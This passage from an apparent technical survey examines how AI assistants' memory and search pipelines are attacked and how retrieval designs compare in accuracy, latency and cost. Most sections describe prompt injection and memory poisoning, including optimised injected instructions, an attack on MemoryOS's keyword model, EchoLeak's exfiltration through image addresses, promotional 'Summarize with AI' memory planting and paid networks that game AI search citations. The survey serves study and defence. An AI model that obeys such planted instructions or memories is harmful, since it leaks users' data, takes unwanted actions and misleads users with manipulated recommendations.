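| Embedding lookup (estimated) | 42–75 | 0–9 | 3–70 | 10–28 |

On related queries, the search method hardly affected how often the attack succeeded, and the share of false working habits a model stored mattered far more. The third column shows 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56% to 70% for the other four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 3% of the false habits, so no search method could make the attack succeed more often than that.

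The last cell of the table probably overstates the danger of embedding lookup for unrelated tasks, where it ranks as the worst method, behind even putting every memory in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues did not measure how often models used memories found by embedding lookup, so they applied the usage rate measured with the LLM selector. The selector passed on few memories for unrelated tasks, presumably those that seemed to fit best, and a model is more likely to use a memory that fits. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the selector passed on 12 false memories and the model used 5, a rate of 42%. Embedding lookup retrieved all 66 false memories that Gemini had stored, most of which fitted the task poorly. With every memory in the prompt, Gemini used 10.6% of them. Applying that rate to embedding lookup lowers the estimate for Gemini from 27.5% to 7%.

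An LLM selector therefore seems to limit a false memory's influence mostly to the subjects it concerns, but the main risk remains. Preventing false memories from being stored would help with any search method, but the defences that Pulipaka and colleagues tried were unreliable. With an optimised warning in the system prompt, GPT-5.4 stored none of the false preferences and beliefs, down from 99%. Kimi K2.6 stored 6%, down from 95%, but an attack adapted to defended prompts raised this to 65%.

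### Five complete memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The agent started each task with nothing from earlier tasks except what the memory system retrieved, and wrote a record of the task to memory when it finished. The attacker's text was an instruction to take a specific action, such as transferring $10 to the attacker's account or recommending a particular hotel. It appeared only once, usually in the result of a tool call during the first task, so any effect on later tasks had to come through memory.

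The systems differ in what they store, what they return and whether an LLM helps with the search.

| System | What it stores | What it returns for a new task | LLM named at query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | a note on each session, linked to related notes | 5 notes, including linked ones | unclear |
| Graphiti | session text, with entities and relations extracted from it | 10 facts about relations | a reranker |
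| Letta | a core memory, past conversations and an archive | the core memory and 5 results from each of two searches | none |
| Mem0 | facts extracted from sessions | up to 20 facts | none |
| Memora | extracted facts, search cues and original sessions | facts together with linked sessions | a model that directs the search |

At each of up to four steps, Memora's LLM can stop the search, follow links or rewrite the query. Mem0 combines embeddings, BM25 and a search for named entities, without an added reranker. Yang and colleagues describe A-MEM's search as "agentic" but don't say whether an LLM runs when a query arrives.

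The first attacks used ordinary texts. A stronger LLM then optimised the wording for each system. It received a description of how the system stored and retrieved memories, proposed texts, and tried them in a separate practice environment with different tools. After each trial, it was told how many later tasks had turned out as the attacker wanted and roughly where the text had failed. A text could be lost in storage, left out of the search results, or retrieved but ignored.

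The next table covers the 93 sequences that stay within one kind of task, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. "Retrieved" is the percentage of later tasks for which the system returned at least part of the attacker's text, even if reworded. "Influenced" is the percentage of later tasks on which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| System | Retrieved, original text | Retrieved, optimised text | Influenced, original text | Influenced, optimised text |
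|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 | 93.4 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 | 30.6 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | 64.9 | 72.2 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 71.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 86.2 | 92.8 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Graphiti and Memora both use an LLM at query time, but Graphiti retrieved the original text least often and Memora almost the most often. Letta and Mem0, for which Yang and colleagues name no query-time LLM, fall in between. Knowing whether a system uses an LLM to search therefore doesn't help predict these results.

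Optimising the attacker's text increased its influence on every system, but mostly not by improving retrieval. When Letta returned the text, the agent did what the attacker wanted on 24% of tasks with the original version and 64% with the optimised one. Mem0 is the clearest exception, because optimisation raised the share of sequences in which the text reached memory from 61% to 77%.

### Search method and storage method change together

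Yang and colleagues note that they compared complete systems, with different rules for selecting memories and different limits on how many to return. This matters when interpreting Graphiti's low figures. Graphiti stored at least part of the original text in 98% of sequences, so the loss came after storage. In one banking run the researchers inspected, it had stored the attacker's text word for word as part of the session, but its search returns only extracted facts about relations, and those facts didn't include the instruction. A reranker can't promote text that the search never returns, so Graphiti's low figures may be weak evidence of how its LLM reranker treats hostile text.

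Besides its search model, Memora's high figures are also explained by the links it keeps between extracted facts and their original sessions. In one example, the search found 12 facts and brought in 7 linked sessions. The session with the attacker's text did not match the query itself, but a harmless fact linked to it. Letta has another route for such text, because it supplies its core memory on every task regardless of the query.

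In a controlled test, Pulipaka and colleagues gave identical conversations to five LLMs that decide what to store in memory. The share of false memories stored ranged from 24% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 64% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two systems with the same search method could therefore differ that much just because different models write their memories.

When an agent obeys a harmful memory it has retrieved, it can also make later harmful retrievals more likely. If it sends the attacker's email during its fourth task, for example, the record of that task becomes a new memory containing the same behaviour. With A-MEM, 40% of harmful retrievals included such later copies or rewritten entries when the attack used the original text, compared with 63% when it used the optimised text. A high retrieval rate can therefore be partly due to the agent's earlier obedience rather than a weakness in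 the search.

The differences between systems don't hold in every setting either. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations and mixed the four kinds of task, the figures changed as follows.

| System | Retrieved (%) | Influenced (%) | Sequences with at least one influenced task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 38.0 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 5.3 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
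| Letta | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 44.2 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

Letta went from being the most influenced system to the only one not influenced. It still returned the text on 56% of later tasks in mixed sequences without the earlier conversations, so mixing the tasks did not cause most of its drop in retrieval. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core memory. Although Memora's figure was only 5%, the attacker succeeded at least once in 45% of these sequences, which run to as many as 60 tasks.

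Researchers could isolate the effect of the search method by freezing one system's store after the attack and running the same queries with and without the LLM, returning the same number of memories each time. They could start by switching off Graphiti's reranker or replacing Memora's search model with a single fixed search.

### A false memory is not an instruction to the selector

The experiments described so far measure whether a search returns hostile text, but not whether an LLM selector obeys it. Suppose the Riverside memory also contained an instruction for any model choosing memories to include it for every query. A selector that then returned the memory when the employee asked for help with a spreadsheet would be following that injected instruction. An embedding lookup couldn't follow the instruction, although the added words would change the memory's vector.

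The false memories in *Hidden in Memory* contained facts, preferences and working habits, not instructions to the selector. The low retrieval rates on unrelated queries therefore show that GPT-OSS-20B judges relevance well, but not whether it would resist a direct instruction. In a small test of the first stage of the attack, the same model never stored a false memory, which suggests it may resist injections better than most models. That would make it unrepresentative of other selectors. The texts in *MemoryDojo* did contain instructions, but for the agent that carries out tasks. The optimiser could try wording that would also influence Graphiti's reranker or Memora's search model. However, Yang and colleagues chose the final texts by what the agent did later, so the results don't show whether the texts worked by manipulating the search or by persuading the agent.

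Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, came nearer to an attack on the search machinery. Their main target, MemoryOS, groups past exchanges by topic. To decide whether an exchange *p* belongs in a group *g*, it combines two measures:

$$\text{sim}(p,g)=\lambda\cos(\mathbf{p},\mathbf{g})+(1-\lambda)\,J(p,g)$$

The first is the cosine similarity between the vector of the exchange and the vector of the group's summary. The second, *J*, is the number of keywords the two share divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. An LLM supplies the keywords. λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ and the cosine are both 0.5 and no keywords are shared, the score is 0.25. If each has three keywords and they share two, *J* is 2/4 and the score rises to 0.5, which may be enough for the exchange to join the group.

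The attacker sends the assistant one message. The first part contains an instruction for the keyword model to name a particular topic, such as health, along with phrases typical of that topic. The rest is a short string, optimised using the answering model's weights, that makes the answering model give a reply the attacker chose. When someone later asks about health, MemoryOS searches the groups closest to the question and may return the attacker's message.

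Over the first 50 questions on a topic, MemoryOS retrieved this message 35% of the time on average, compared with 9% for a message that opened with an ordinary paragraph about the topic. The two messages differ both in the instruction to the keyword model and in how widely their wording covers the topic, so this comparison doesn't show how much the instruction contributed. MemGPT, which Tian and colleagues describe as using similarity search, also retrieved the attack's message 37% of the time, compared with an average of 46% on MemoryOS. This suggests that the topic wording accounts for much of the attack's success. The keyword model processes the instruction when MemoryOS stores the exchange, before the victim asks anything, so the attack targets indexing rather than a selector at query time.

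None of these three studies isolates the effect of the selector following an instruction aimed at it. A suitable test would use one store and three versions of the same false memory: alone, with a harmless sentence, and with an instruction of the same length to select it every time. Queries unrelated to the memory would be run through both an LLM selector and an embedding lookup. If the instruction raised retrieval more than the harmless sentence did, and only with the LLM, the likely cause would be that the LLM followed the instruction.

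The reranker experiments suggest that a model selecting memories would sometimes follow injected instructions, since many of the rerankers followed an injected definition of relevance almost every time. An attacker who targets memory also needs the instruction to survive storage. A system that extracts short facts, such as Mem0, may drop or reword the instruction, while one that keeps and returns original sessions, such as Memora, is more likely to pass it to the selecting model intact.

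## Incidents and field tests in deployed systems

Outsiders usually see only a commercial product's question, answer and cited sources, and sometimes its search queries, whereas researchers in a laboratory can log what every stage of a pipeline does. When a commercial product gives a manipulated answer, outsiders often cannot tell whether the rewriter, the reranker or the answering model failed.

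### Which products use a model to search

Providers describe query rewriting more openly than reranking. OpenAI says ChatGPT search typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. The rewriting may also draw on the user's stored memories, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT releases Memory with Search*.

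Google's AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and runs many searches at once, according to Google's description in Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*. Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* reports that this process relies on LLMs and is also used in Deep Search and some AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results.

*Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined ten AI search products, five commercial and five open-source. Eight of them clearly rewrote queries.

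It is harder to find out what ranks the results. OpenAI describes a file search tool for its Assistants interface that rewrites and splits queries, runs keyword and embedding searches, and reranks the results. Developers can choose a ranker, but they can't tell from the option names in OpenAI's *Retrieval*, such as "auto" and "default-2024-08-21", whether it is an LLM or a cross-encoder. They can also weight keyword and embedding matches, as long as at least one weight is above zero. A developer could therefore set the embedding weight to zero to rank by keywords alone, but that wouldn't stop an LLM from writing the query.

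### Private data in queries and commands

In the earlier example of the unannounced merger, a rewriter added a client's name to a search for a restaurant. OpenAI withholds account IDs, device IDs and IP addresses from Bing and other data providers, although it may share the user's approximate location. This hides who asked, but a client's name in the query would still reach the provider.

Workspaces can use an "offline" web search, which searches only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or cached. OpenAI says this makes queries less likely to reach an outside search company but doesn't eliminate all risk. An injected instruction could still change the query, but fewer outsiders could read it.

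EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot disclosed in June 2025, let attackers extract private data. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the search could return that email along with internal files. The model would then put private data into the web address of an image, and the employee's browser would send the data out when it loaded the image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected. The failure was in the answering model and the software that displayed its output, not in the search.

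CVE-2024-8309, published in October 2024, is an injection vulnerability in GraphCypherQAChain, a component of the LangChain toolkit that has an LLM translate a question into a graph database command and then runs it. In version 0.2.5, an attacker could word the question so that the LLM wrote a command to read, change or delete data. Developers now have to set an option acknowledging the danger before the component will run, but this doesn't stop an injection. LangChain also advises them to limit the damage by giving the component's database account as few permissions as possible.

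### Companies that plant recommendations in memory

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were trying to plant false memories in AI assistants, as researchers had done in the experiments described earlier. Its security team examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, intended to plant promotional memories.

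The usual method is a "Summarize with AI" button on a website. The button opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts contained a full sales pitch. All the companies were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Free software generates the buttons, so a website owner needs no technical skill to add one.

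The assistant receives the prompt as if the user had typed it, so a defence that marks retrieved documents as untrusted wouldn't apply. The failure occurs when the assistant decides what to store, before it searches its memory. A planted memory might also affect later web searches, since ChatGPT can use stored memories when it rewrites search queries, but Microsoft doesn't report a case of this.

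Microsoft didn't measure how many people clicked the buttons or how often an assistant stored the memory. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. Its defences include filtering prompts, separating the user's instructions from outside content, and letting users view and delete memories.

Incident databases can introduce errors of their own. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the number of companies as over 50, which appears to be the number of prompts. This overstates the number of companies by about 60%.

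Even an accurate incident report can't show how often attacks happen or how often they fail. Calculating a failure rate requires counting every attempt, including those that had no effect and that nobody noticed. Victims can also miss a successful attack, because a biased recommendation looks like any other. CVE numbers don't provide these rates either, because a flaw can receive one without anyone having exploited it.

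### Hidden instructions on the public web

Scanning web pages comes closer to counting attempted injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched the pages at 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They checked the matches by hand because many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

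They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Two further sources that scan internet servers raised the total to 15,387. The table shows what these injections were for; some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | output random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content | 4,093 | do not reuse personal or copyrighted material |
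| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | drop the current task and do something else |
| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | promote a product, cite this page or write a positive review |
| Extract data | 13 | reveal the system prompt or secrets |

About 10% of the injections were meant to manipulate reputation, the aim closest to that of the ranking attacks described earlier. Of the disruptive injections, 157 contained commands, including some to delete database tables.

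Around half of the injections were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. A search tool that indexes only a page's text would never pass these to a model. Most of the rest were also invisible to human readers, for example because the text was tiny or the same colour as the background.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the models received plain text and 1.1% when they received the page's HTML, which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Small models given plain text followed the injection most often, at 8%. In six runs, a model identified the injection but still followed it.

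These rates are far below those in the reranker experiments, partly because Qian and colleagues wrote their injections for a particular ranking task, while most injections on the web targeted crawlers and had nothing to do with ranking or summarising. The 1.6% therefore measures how dangerous the web's existing injections are to a model that summarises pages, not how well such a model would resist a competent attacker. The scan also missed injections in other languages or with unusual wording, and pages that manipulate a model without giving it an instruction.

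Many of the injections had been online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an injection in that copy.

Google also scanned Common Crawl and found that most injections were pranks, attempts to deter AI systems, or promotion. Some of the promotional injections seemed to come from automated marketing software. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual website owners. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the starting level could have been very low. Neither scan covered most social media, where Google says people have also observed injections.

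### Tests on live AI search engines

The first tests of ranking manipulation on commercial AI search date from 2024. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reviews two of them. Nestaas and colleagues raised the rate at which an AI search product recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. Pfrommer and colleagues raised a page's ranking by about three places on a Perplexity model, but they gave the model the page addresses, so their test bypassed the search.

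Chen and colleagues tested whole products, starting with conventional spam. They collected 1,000 pairs of a search phrase and a website that had used a known trick to rank in Google's top 50 for that phrase. They entered each phrase three times into nine AI search products and calculated that the products blocked 99.78% of the spam sites. Perplexity and Komo, a smaller commercial product, let the most through. Multiplying the rates for each stage gives about 0.6% let through for Perplexity and 1.6% for Komo.

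Chen and colleagues counted a site as blocked whenever it didn't appear in a product's results, which overstates how well the products defend against spam. They had selected the sites because Google returned them, so any search engine that ranks pages differently would have missed many of them even with no defence. For ChatGPT, 75.8% of attacks counted as blocked because it didn't search at all. In about two-thirds of those cases, it had taken the search phrase for a statement, so it presumably wouldn't have retrieved legitimate websites either.

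The same problem affects their evidence on rewriting. When they entered the products' rewritten queries into Google, 98% no longer returned the original spam site. Rewording gave almost no protection in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory test, but success was harder for the spam sites because it required staying in Google's top 50 after the search phrase changed. A fair test of rewriting as a defence would also measure how many legitimate sites it removes.

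Rewriting can also help an attacker who can predict it. Chen and colleagues put 450 test websites online, each promoting an invented brand, and asked the products to recommend one while searching only the researchers' own domain. The sites were divided equally among nine versions. One version contained no manipulation, and another contained queries that an LLM had predicted a rewriter would produce. The table shows the percentage of each product's retrieved test sites that belonged to each version. If the manipulation made no difference, each version's share would be about 11%.

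| Product | No manipulation | Predicted queries added | Text split into shorter paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7 | 20 | 28 |
| Komo | 8 | 24 | 30 |
| Open WebUI | 9 | 27 | 29 |
| Khoj | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Storm | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| Perplexica | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| GPT Researcher | 0 | 22 | 65 |

The attack is keyword stuffing aimed at the rewritten query instead of the user's question. The attacker only guessed the rewriter's output, and the rewriter worked as intended. Adding the predicted queries helped on six of the seven products, and on four the manipulated sites' share was more than double that of the unmanipulated sites. Google treats pages made for fan-out queries as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

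The test sites competed only with one another, so these shares don't show how often such a site would outrank real ones. The tests also used older versions of the products. ChatGPT (gpt-4o-mini) and Gemini (gemini-1.5) refused to open the test sites. The researchers did not test prompt injections.

A more recent test used current models but left out the search step. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, saved the web pages that two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, had found for recommendation questions. They edited one page to promote a business it already mentioned, then gave all the pages back to the model in the same order. An attacking LLM had up to 20 attempts to get the business into first place and was given the resulting rank after each one. It succeeded in 62 of 124 trials. When the researchers reused the successful edits in new sessions,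 the business came first about 80% of the time.

Simple claims that the business was the best, and ready-made ranked lists, generally worked better than instructions. This matches the whole-pipeline results, where persuasive reviews reached the recommendations more often than the fixed instruction did. The set of pages never changed, so the failure came from the answering model. Caville and colleagues couldn't run the same test on OpenAI's or Google's models because neither company's interface both shows the text of the fetched pages and accepts an edited copy as a search result.

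*GEO-Bench* and most other ranking studies avoid the live web for practical and ethical reasons, since a false claim on a public page can mislead real customers. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used an LLM to write false sources of about the same quality as real search results, with fictional addresses and authors, and kept them in a closed test environment. The researchers still had to check the names, because the invented brands matched real products in 14 of the 44 tasks.

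### A paid network in the answers of nine assistants

The largest field study, *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined a commercial operation that was already running. The researchers paid a Chinese marketing company to publish two articles about a fictitious business. They then searched for other accounts that promoted several clients, copied each other's titles or posted about the same client on the same day. They found 3,755 accounts on three content platforms. The 1,985 they analysed had published about 466,000 promotional articles. Only the two articles the researchers commissioned are known to be paid for, and they inferred the rest from posting patterns.

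The accounts often had names like those of news outlets, but on the video platform Bilibili the median account had only nine followers. Their most common format was a ranked list of products with the client first, under a title worded like a buyer's question. The articles seem to be written more for search engines and assistants than for human readers.

The researchers then asked nine assistants to recommend products in categories that the articles targeted. The table shows results for six of them, in per cent. The first three columns are shares of cited pages. The last two, from a separate set of questions, show how often answers named the network's client and a leading rival.

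| Assistant | Written by a network account | Including likely copies | Including any page that names the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18 | 22 | 38 | 46 | 76 |
| 360 AI Search | 1 | 7 | 15 | 74 | 64 |
| Gemini | 2 | 4 | 18 | 64 | 79 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 16 | 43 | 62 |
| Google AI Overviews | 2 | 3 | 13 | 59 | 71 |
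| DeepSeek | 0 | 2 | 5 | 36 | 64 |

Across all nine assistants, network accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages. The share was 20% when the researchers counted every page that named the client, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. Both figures apply only to questions the network was already targeting, so the share across all questions people ask must be much smaller.

It is unclear how much the articles changed the answers. Assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of the others, but a well-known brand would appear more often in both pages and answers even without paid articles. Clients that published more weren't named more often. The study doesn't compare these answers with answers about the same brands from before the campaign.

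In the clearest case, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles since June 2024 naming one client, a bicycle brand. Many of the articles described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers. Google AI Overviews, given the same question, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

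Outsiders can't tell whether those searches cited a network article because it matched the user's question, because it matched a rewritten query, or because a reranker moved it up. Wenxin's high figures may also reflect a preference for certain websites, since 27% of its citations led to Baijiahao, a publishing platform that Baidu owns. Network accounts on Baijiahao were far more likely to be cited than those on Bilibili (13 of 62, compared with 4 of 391). Replacing an LLM reranker with BM25 wouldn't remove such a preference, and articles titled like buyers' questions should do well under keyword scoring too.

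None of this required a hidden instruction, so an injection filter would have nothing to detect. It isn't always clear whether such text is an attack. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, point out that a shop can raise its chances of being selected by claiming to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones", and that conventional search optimisation encourages pages to match what people search for. Chinese law uses disclosure as the test and requires advertising to be recognisable as such.

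The articles also change quickly. A national television programme exposed the practice in March 2026, using ranked lists as its example. Such lists fell from 50% of the main Bilibili accounts' promotional articles in December 2025 to 18% by September 2026, as the accounts moved to buyer questions and other formats. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend examining how accounts coordinate rather than single articles, and treating pages from one network as a single source. A network with thousands of accounts would pass a test that only counts websites, like the one in Luo and colleagues' defence, so the assistant would first have to detect that the accounts belong together.

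## Accuracy, latency and cost of each retrieval design

Removing LLMs from the search stages rules out several attacks, but it can make search less accurate. The loss depends mostly on the kind of question. A small cross-encoder is nearly as accurate as much larger models on ordinary web queries, but a large model helps more with questions that need reasoning.

### Ordinary questions and questions that need reasoning

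*Decision Models as Rerankers* compares 31 ways of reranking the same search results. Nine use dedicated rerankers, which only judge relevance. The other 22 use decision models, a type of model introduced in September 2026 that answers a question about a text with probabilities instead of generating text. A decision model can judge each passage in a separate request or choose among all the passages in a single request.

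The tests include 97 web queries from TREC Deep Learning, 1,510 queries from BEIR, which covers subjects such as science and news, and 1,384 from BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document requires reasoning, not just matching words or meaning. BM25 supplied up to 100 documents per query, and the rerankers read the first 512 tokens of each. The table gives nDCG@10. The costs and times are for the 2019 web queries. Costs are list prices, and times are medians measured from one computer in Europe.

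| System | Type | TREC DL | BEIR | BRIGHT | Cost per 1,000 queries | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | word counts | 0.493 | 0.438 | 0.137 | – | – |
| MiniLM-L6 | cross-encoder, 23 million parameters | 0.701 | 0.471 | 0.121 | own hardware | – |
| Qwen3 Reranker 8B | dedicated reranker | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.204 | $3.32 | 1.7 s |
| Voyage Rerank 3 | commercial reranker | 0.742 | 0.543 | 0.233 | $0.45 | 0.5 s |
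| Cohere Rerank 4 Pro | commercial reranker | 0.729 | 0.547 | 0.235 | $2.50 | 0.7 s |
| Perplexity v1.2 | decision model, one passage per request | 0.723 | 0.528 | 0.253 | $0.40 | 1.8 s if all requests run at once |
| Perplexity v1.3 | decision model, all passages in one request | 0.712 | 0.529 | 0.263 | $0.20 | 1.2 s |

An LLM reranker adds little accuracy on web queries like these. MiniLM-L6 scored within about 0.04 of the best reranker in the table, though it had an advantage because its training data came from the same source as the queries. Llama-3.3-70B, which has about 3,000 times as many parameters, scored 0.729 on the 2019 queries in Yin and colleagues' tests before the attacks ruined its rankings.

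On BRIGHT, MiniLM-L6 made BM25's ranking slightly worse, while the best decision model nearly doubled BM25's score. The improved score is still low, partly because BM25 missed many relevant documents. In BRIGHT's two sets about mathematical theorems, BM25's first 100 results contained a relevant document for only 18% to 20% of queries.

A better first stage might help more than a better reranker. *DecisionRank* (2026) took its BRIGHT candidates from ReasonIR-8B, an encoder trained for reasoning, and searched with queries that GPT-4 had expanded with reasoning. The decision model Jev scored 0.363 when it chose among these candidates. In *Decision Models as Rerankers*, a version of Jev that judged BM25's candidates one at a time scored 0.250. The encoder, the queries and the request format all changed, so we can't attribute the gain to query rewriting alone.

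Combining keyword and embedding lookup finds more of the relevant documents than either does alone. In *CeQe* (2026), the hybrid raised recall@100 by an average of about 10% over keyword lookup (BM25) and 4% over embeddings. It took 29 to 58 milliseconds per query, depending on the dataset.

How much embeddings help depends on the encoder. On 400 questions about long German documents in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, Qwen3 Embedding 8B put 70.5% of the relevant documents in its first 20 results, and mistral-embed put 36.8% there. One likely reason for the gap is that mistral-embed could process only about the first 8,000 tokens of a document. BM25 found 70% and 73% on two samples of 100 questions each.

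An LLM can also rerank well without training for the task. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches social media posts to scientific papers and reports MRR@5, the average over all queries of 1/rank of the correct paper, counting 0 if the paper isn't in the first five. BM25 alone scored about 51% and a hybrid 52%, as calculated from the reported gains. Reranking with the LLM Qwen2.5-14B, which scored each candidate separately, raised these to 61% and 64%. The comparison is with no reranking, so a cross-encoder might have provided part of the gains. The LLM took about 11 hours for 6,076 queries on two Nvidia A40 processors, or 6.5 seconds per query.

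### Research agents

BrowseComp-Plus tests agents that search repeatedly. It has 830 questions that require evidence from several web pages, and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, reported that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, making 23 searches per question, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, making 22.

Much of BM25's apparent weakness may come from its settings. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, point out that the default constants, $k_1$ = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, correct too little for length in a collection whose documents average 7,846 tokens. Suppose a query word occurs twice in a document of average length and ten times in one five times as long. The word is equally dense in both, but the term-frequency part of the score favours the long one:

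$$\frac{2}{2+0.9\times1}=0.69\qquad\frac{10}{10+0.9\times2.6}=0.81$$

With $k_1$ = 10 and *b* = 1, the two documents tie:

$$\frac{2}{2+10\times1}=\frac{10}{10+10\times5}=0.17$$

The next table gives Meng and colleagues' results with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b as the agent. They ran the experiments on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada, H100 and H200 processors. The agent received the first five results of each search, and passages had at most 250 words.

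| Search tool | Text it searches | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, default settings | whole documents | 25.9% | 32.2 |
| BM25, $k_1$ = 10 and *b* = 1 | whole documents | 50.6% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | documents, up to 4,096 tokens | 42.1% | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | passages | 41.7% | 37.8 |
| BM25, default settings | passages | 57.2% | 31.0 |
| BM25, then monoT5-3B on the first 50 results | passages | 68.9% | 27.6 |
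| BM25, then Rank1-7B on the first 50 results | passages | 68.7% | 26.9 |

Meng and colleagues chose the second row's settings on the test questions, so its 50.6% is probably optimistic. Splitting documents into passages did better without such tuning. Meng and colleagues did not rerun GPT-5, so it is unclear how much of its 14-point gap would remain. With another agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, BM25 on passages reached 44.5%, slightly behind the learned sparse retriever SPLADE at 46.6%.

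BM25 suits agents partly because it matches words, and agents often put names, numbers and phrases in quotation marks in their queries. The reasoning reranker Rank1 performed no better than monoT5. In one case it treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single concept and misjudged the passage's relevance.

The LLM that writes the queries accounts for most of the cost. Running all 830 questions with GPT-5.2 cost $1,000 to $2,000, or $1.20 to $2.40 each, and 354 of them reached the 100-round limit. The agent Tongyi-DR averaged 33 searches per question with BM25 in *AgentIR* (2026).

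Every result stays in the agent's prompt for the rest of the task, so long results raise the cost of each later step. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reduces this cost by searching passages of up to 1,024 tokens but showing the agent only the best segment of each. It divides each passage into about 20 segments that overlap by half, so a segment of a full-length passage is about 98 tokens long. Ten results then take up roughly 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000. The agent can request the surrounding text when it needs more.

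### How many calls a reranker makes

For 100 candidates, a pointwise reranker makes 100 calls. Comparing every pair takes

$$\frac{100\times99}{2}=4{,}950$$

calls. A listwise reranker with windows of 20 that move by 10 makes one call for the bottom window and one for each of the eight moves to the top:

$$\frac{100-20}{10}+1=9$$

Those nine calls read 180 passages in total because the windows overlap, so most passages incur a charge twice.

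Latency depends on both the number of calls and which of them can run in parallel. All 100 pointwise calls can run in parallel because no score depends on another. All 4,950 pairwise comparisons can too, if the operator is willing to pay for them. A sorting algorithm needs only about 100 × log₂(100), or roughly 660, comparisons, but many of them must wait for earlier results. The nine listwise calls must run in sequence because each depends on the one before, and the same is true of the 50 calls in whole-pool setwise ranking.

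Rerankers that make short model calls can still process a lot of text per query. In *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025), a pointwise reranker built on Flan-T5-large processed about 152 tokens in each of 100 calls, or about 15,200 tokens per query. Reranking raised nDCG on the 2019 web queries from 0.506 to 0.557.

### A latency budget

Suppose an assistant has 1.5 seconds to find documents before the answering model starts. The time it needs is

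$$T=t_{\text{rewrite}}+t_{\text{lookup}}+\left\lceil\frac{c}{p}\right\rceil t_{\text{call}}$$

where *c* is the number of ranking calls, *p* is the number that can run at once, and the brackets mean rounding up. *CeQe* measured 43.5 milliseconds for MiniLM to score 128 passages on an Nvidia A100, and its hybrid lookup took around 50 milliseconds. Perplexity v1.2 took a median of 0.61 seconds to rank 100 web passages in a single request. The other times in the table are assumptions: 0.5 seconds to rewrite a query, 0.3 for a pointwise LLM call and 0.8 for a listwise call, which has to write out 20 numbers.

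| Design | Rewriting | Lookup | Ranking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and MiniLM | – | 0.05 s | 0.04 s | 0.09 s |
| Rewriting, hybrid and MiniLM | 0.5 s | 0.05 s | 0.04 s | 0.59 s |
| Hybrid and decision model, one request | – | 0.05 s | 0.61 s | 0.66 s |
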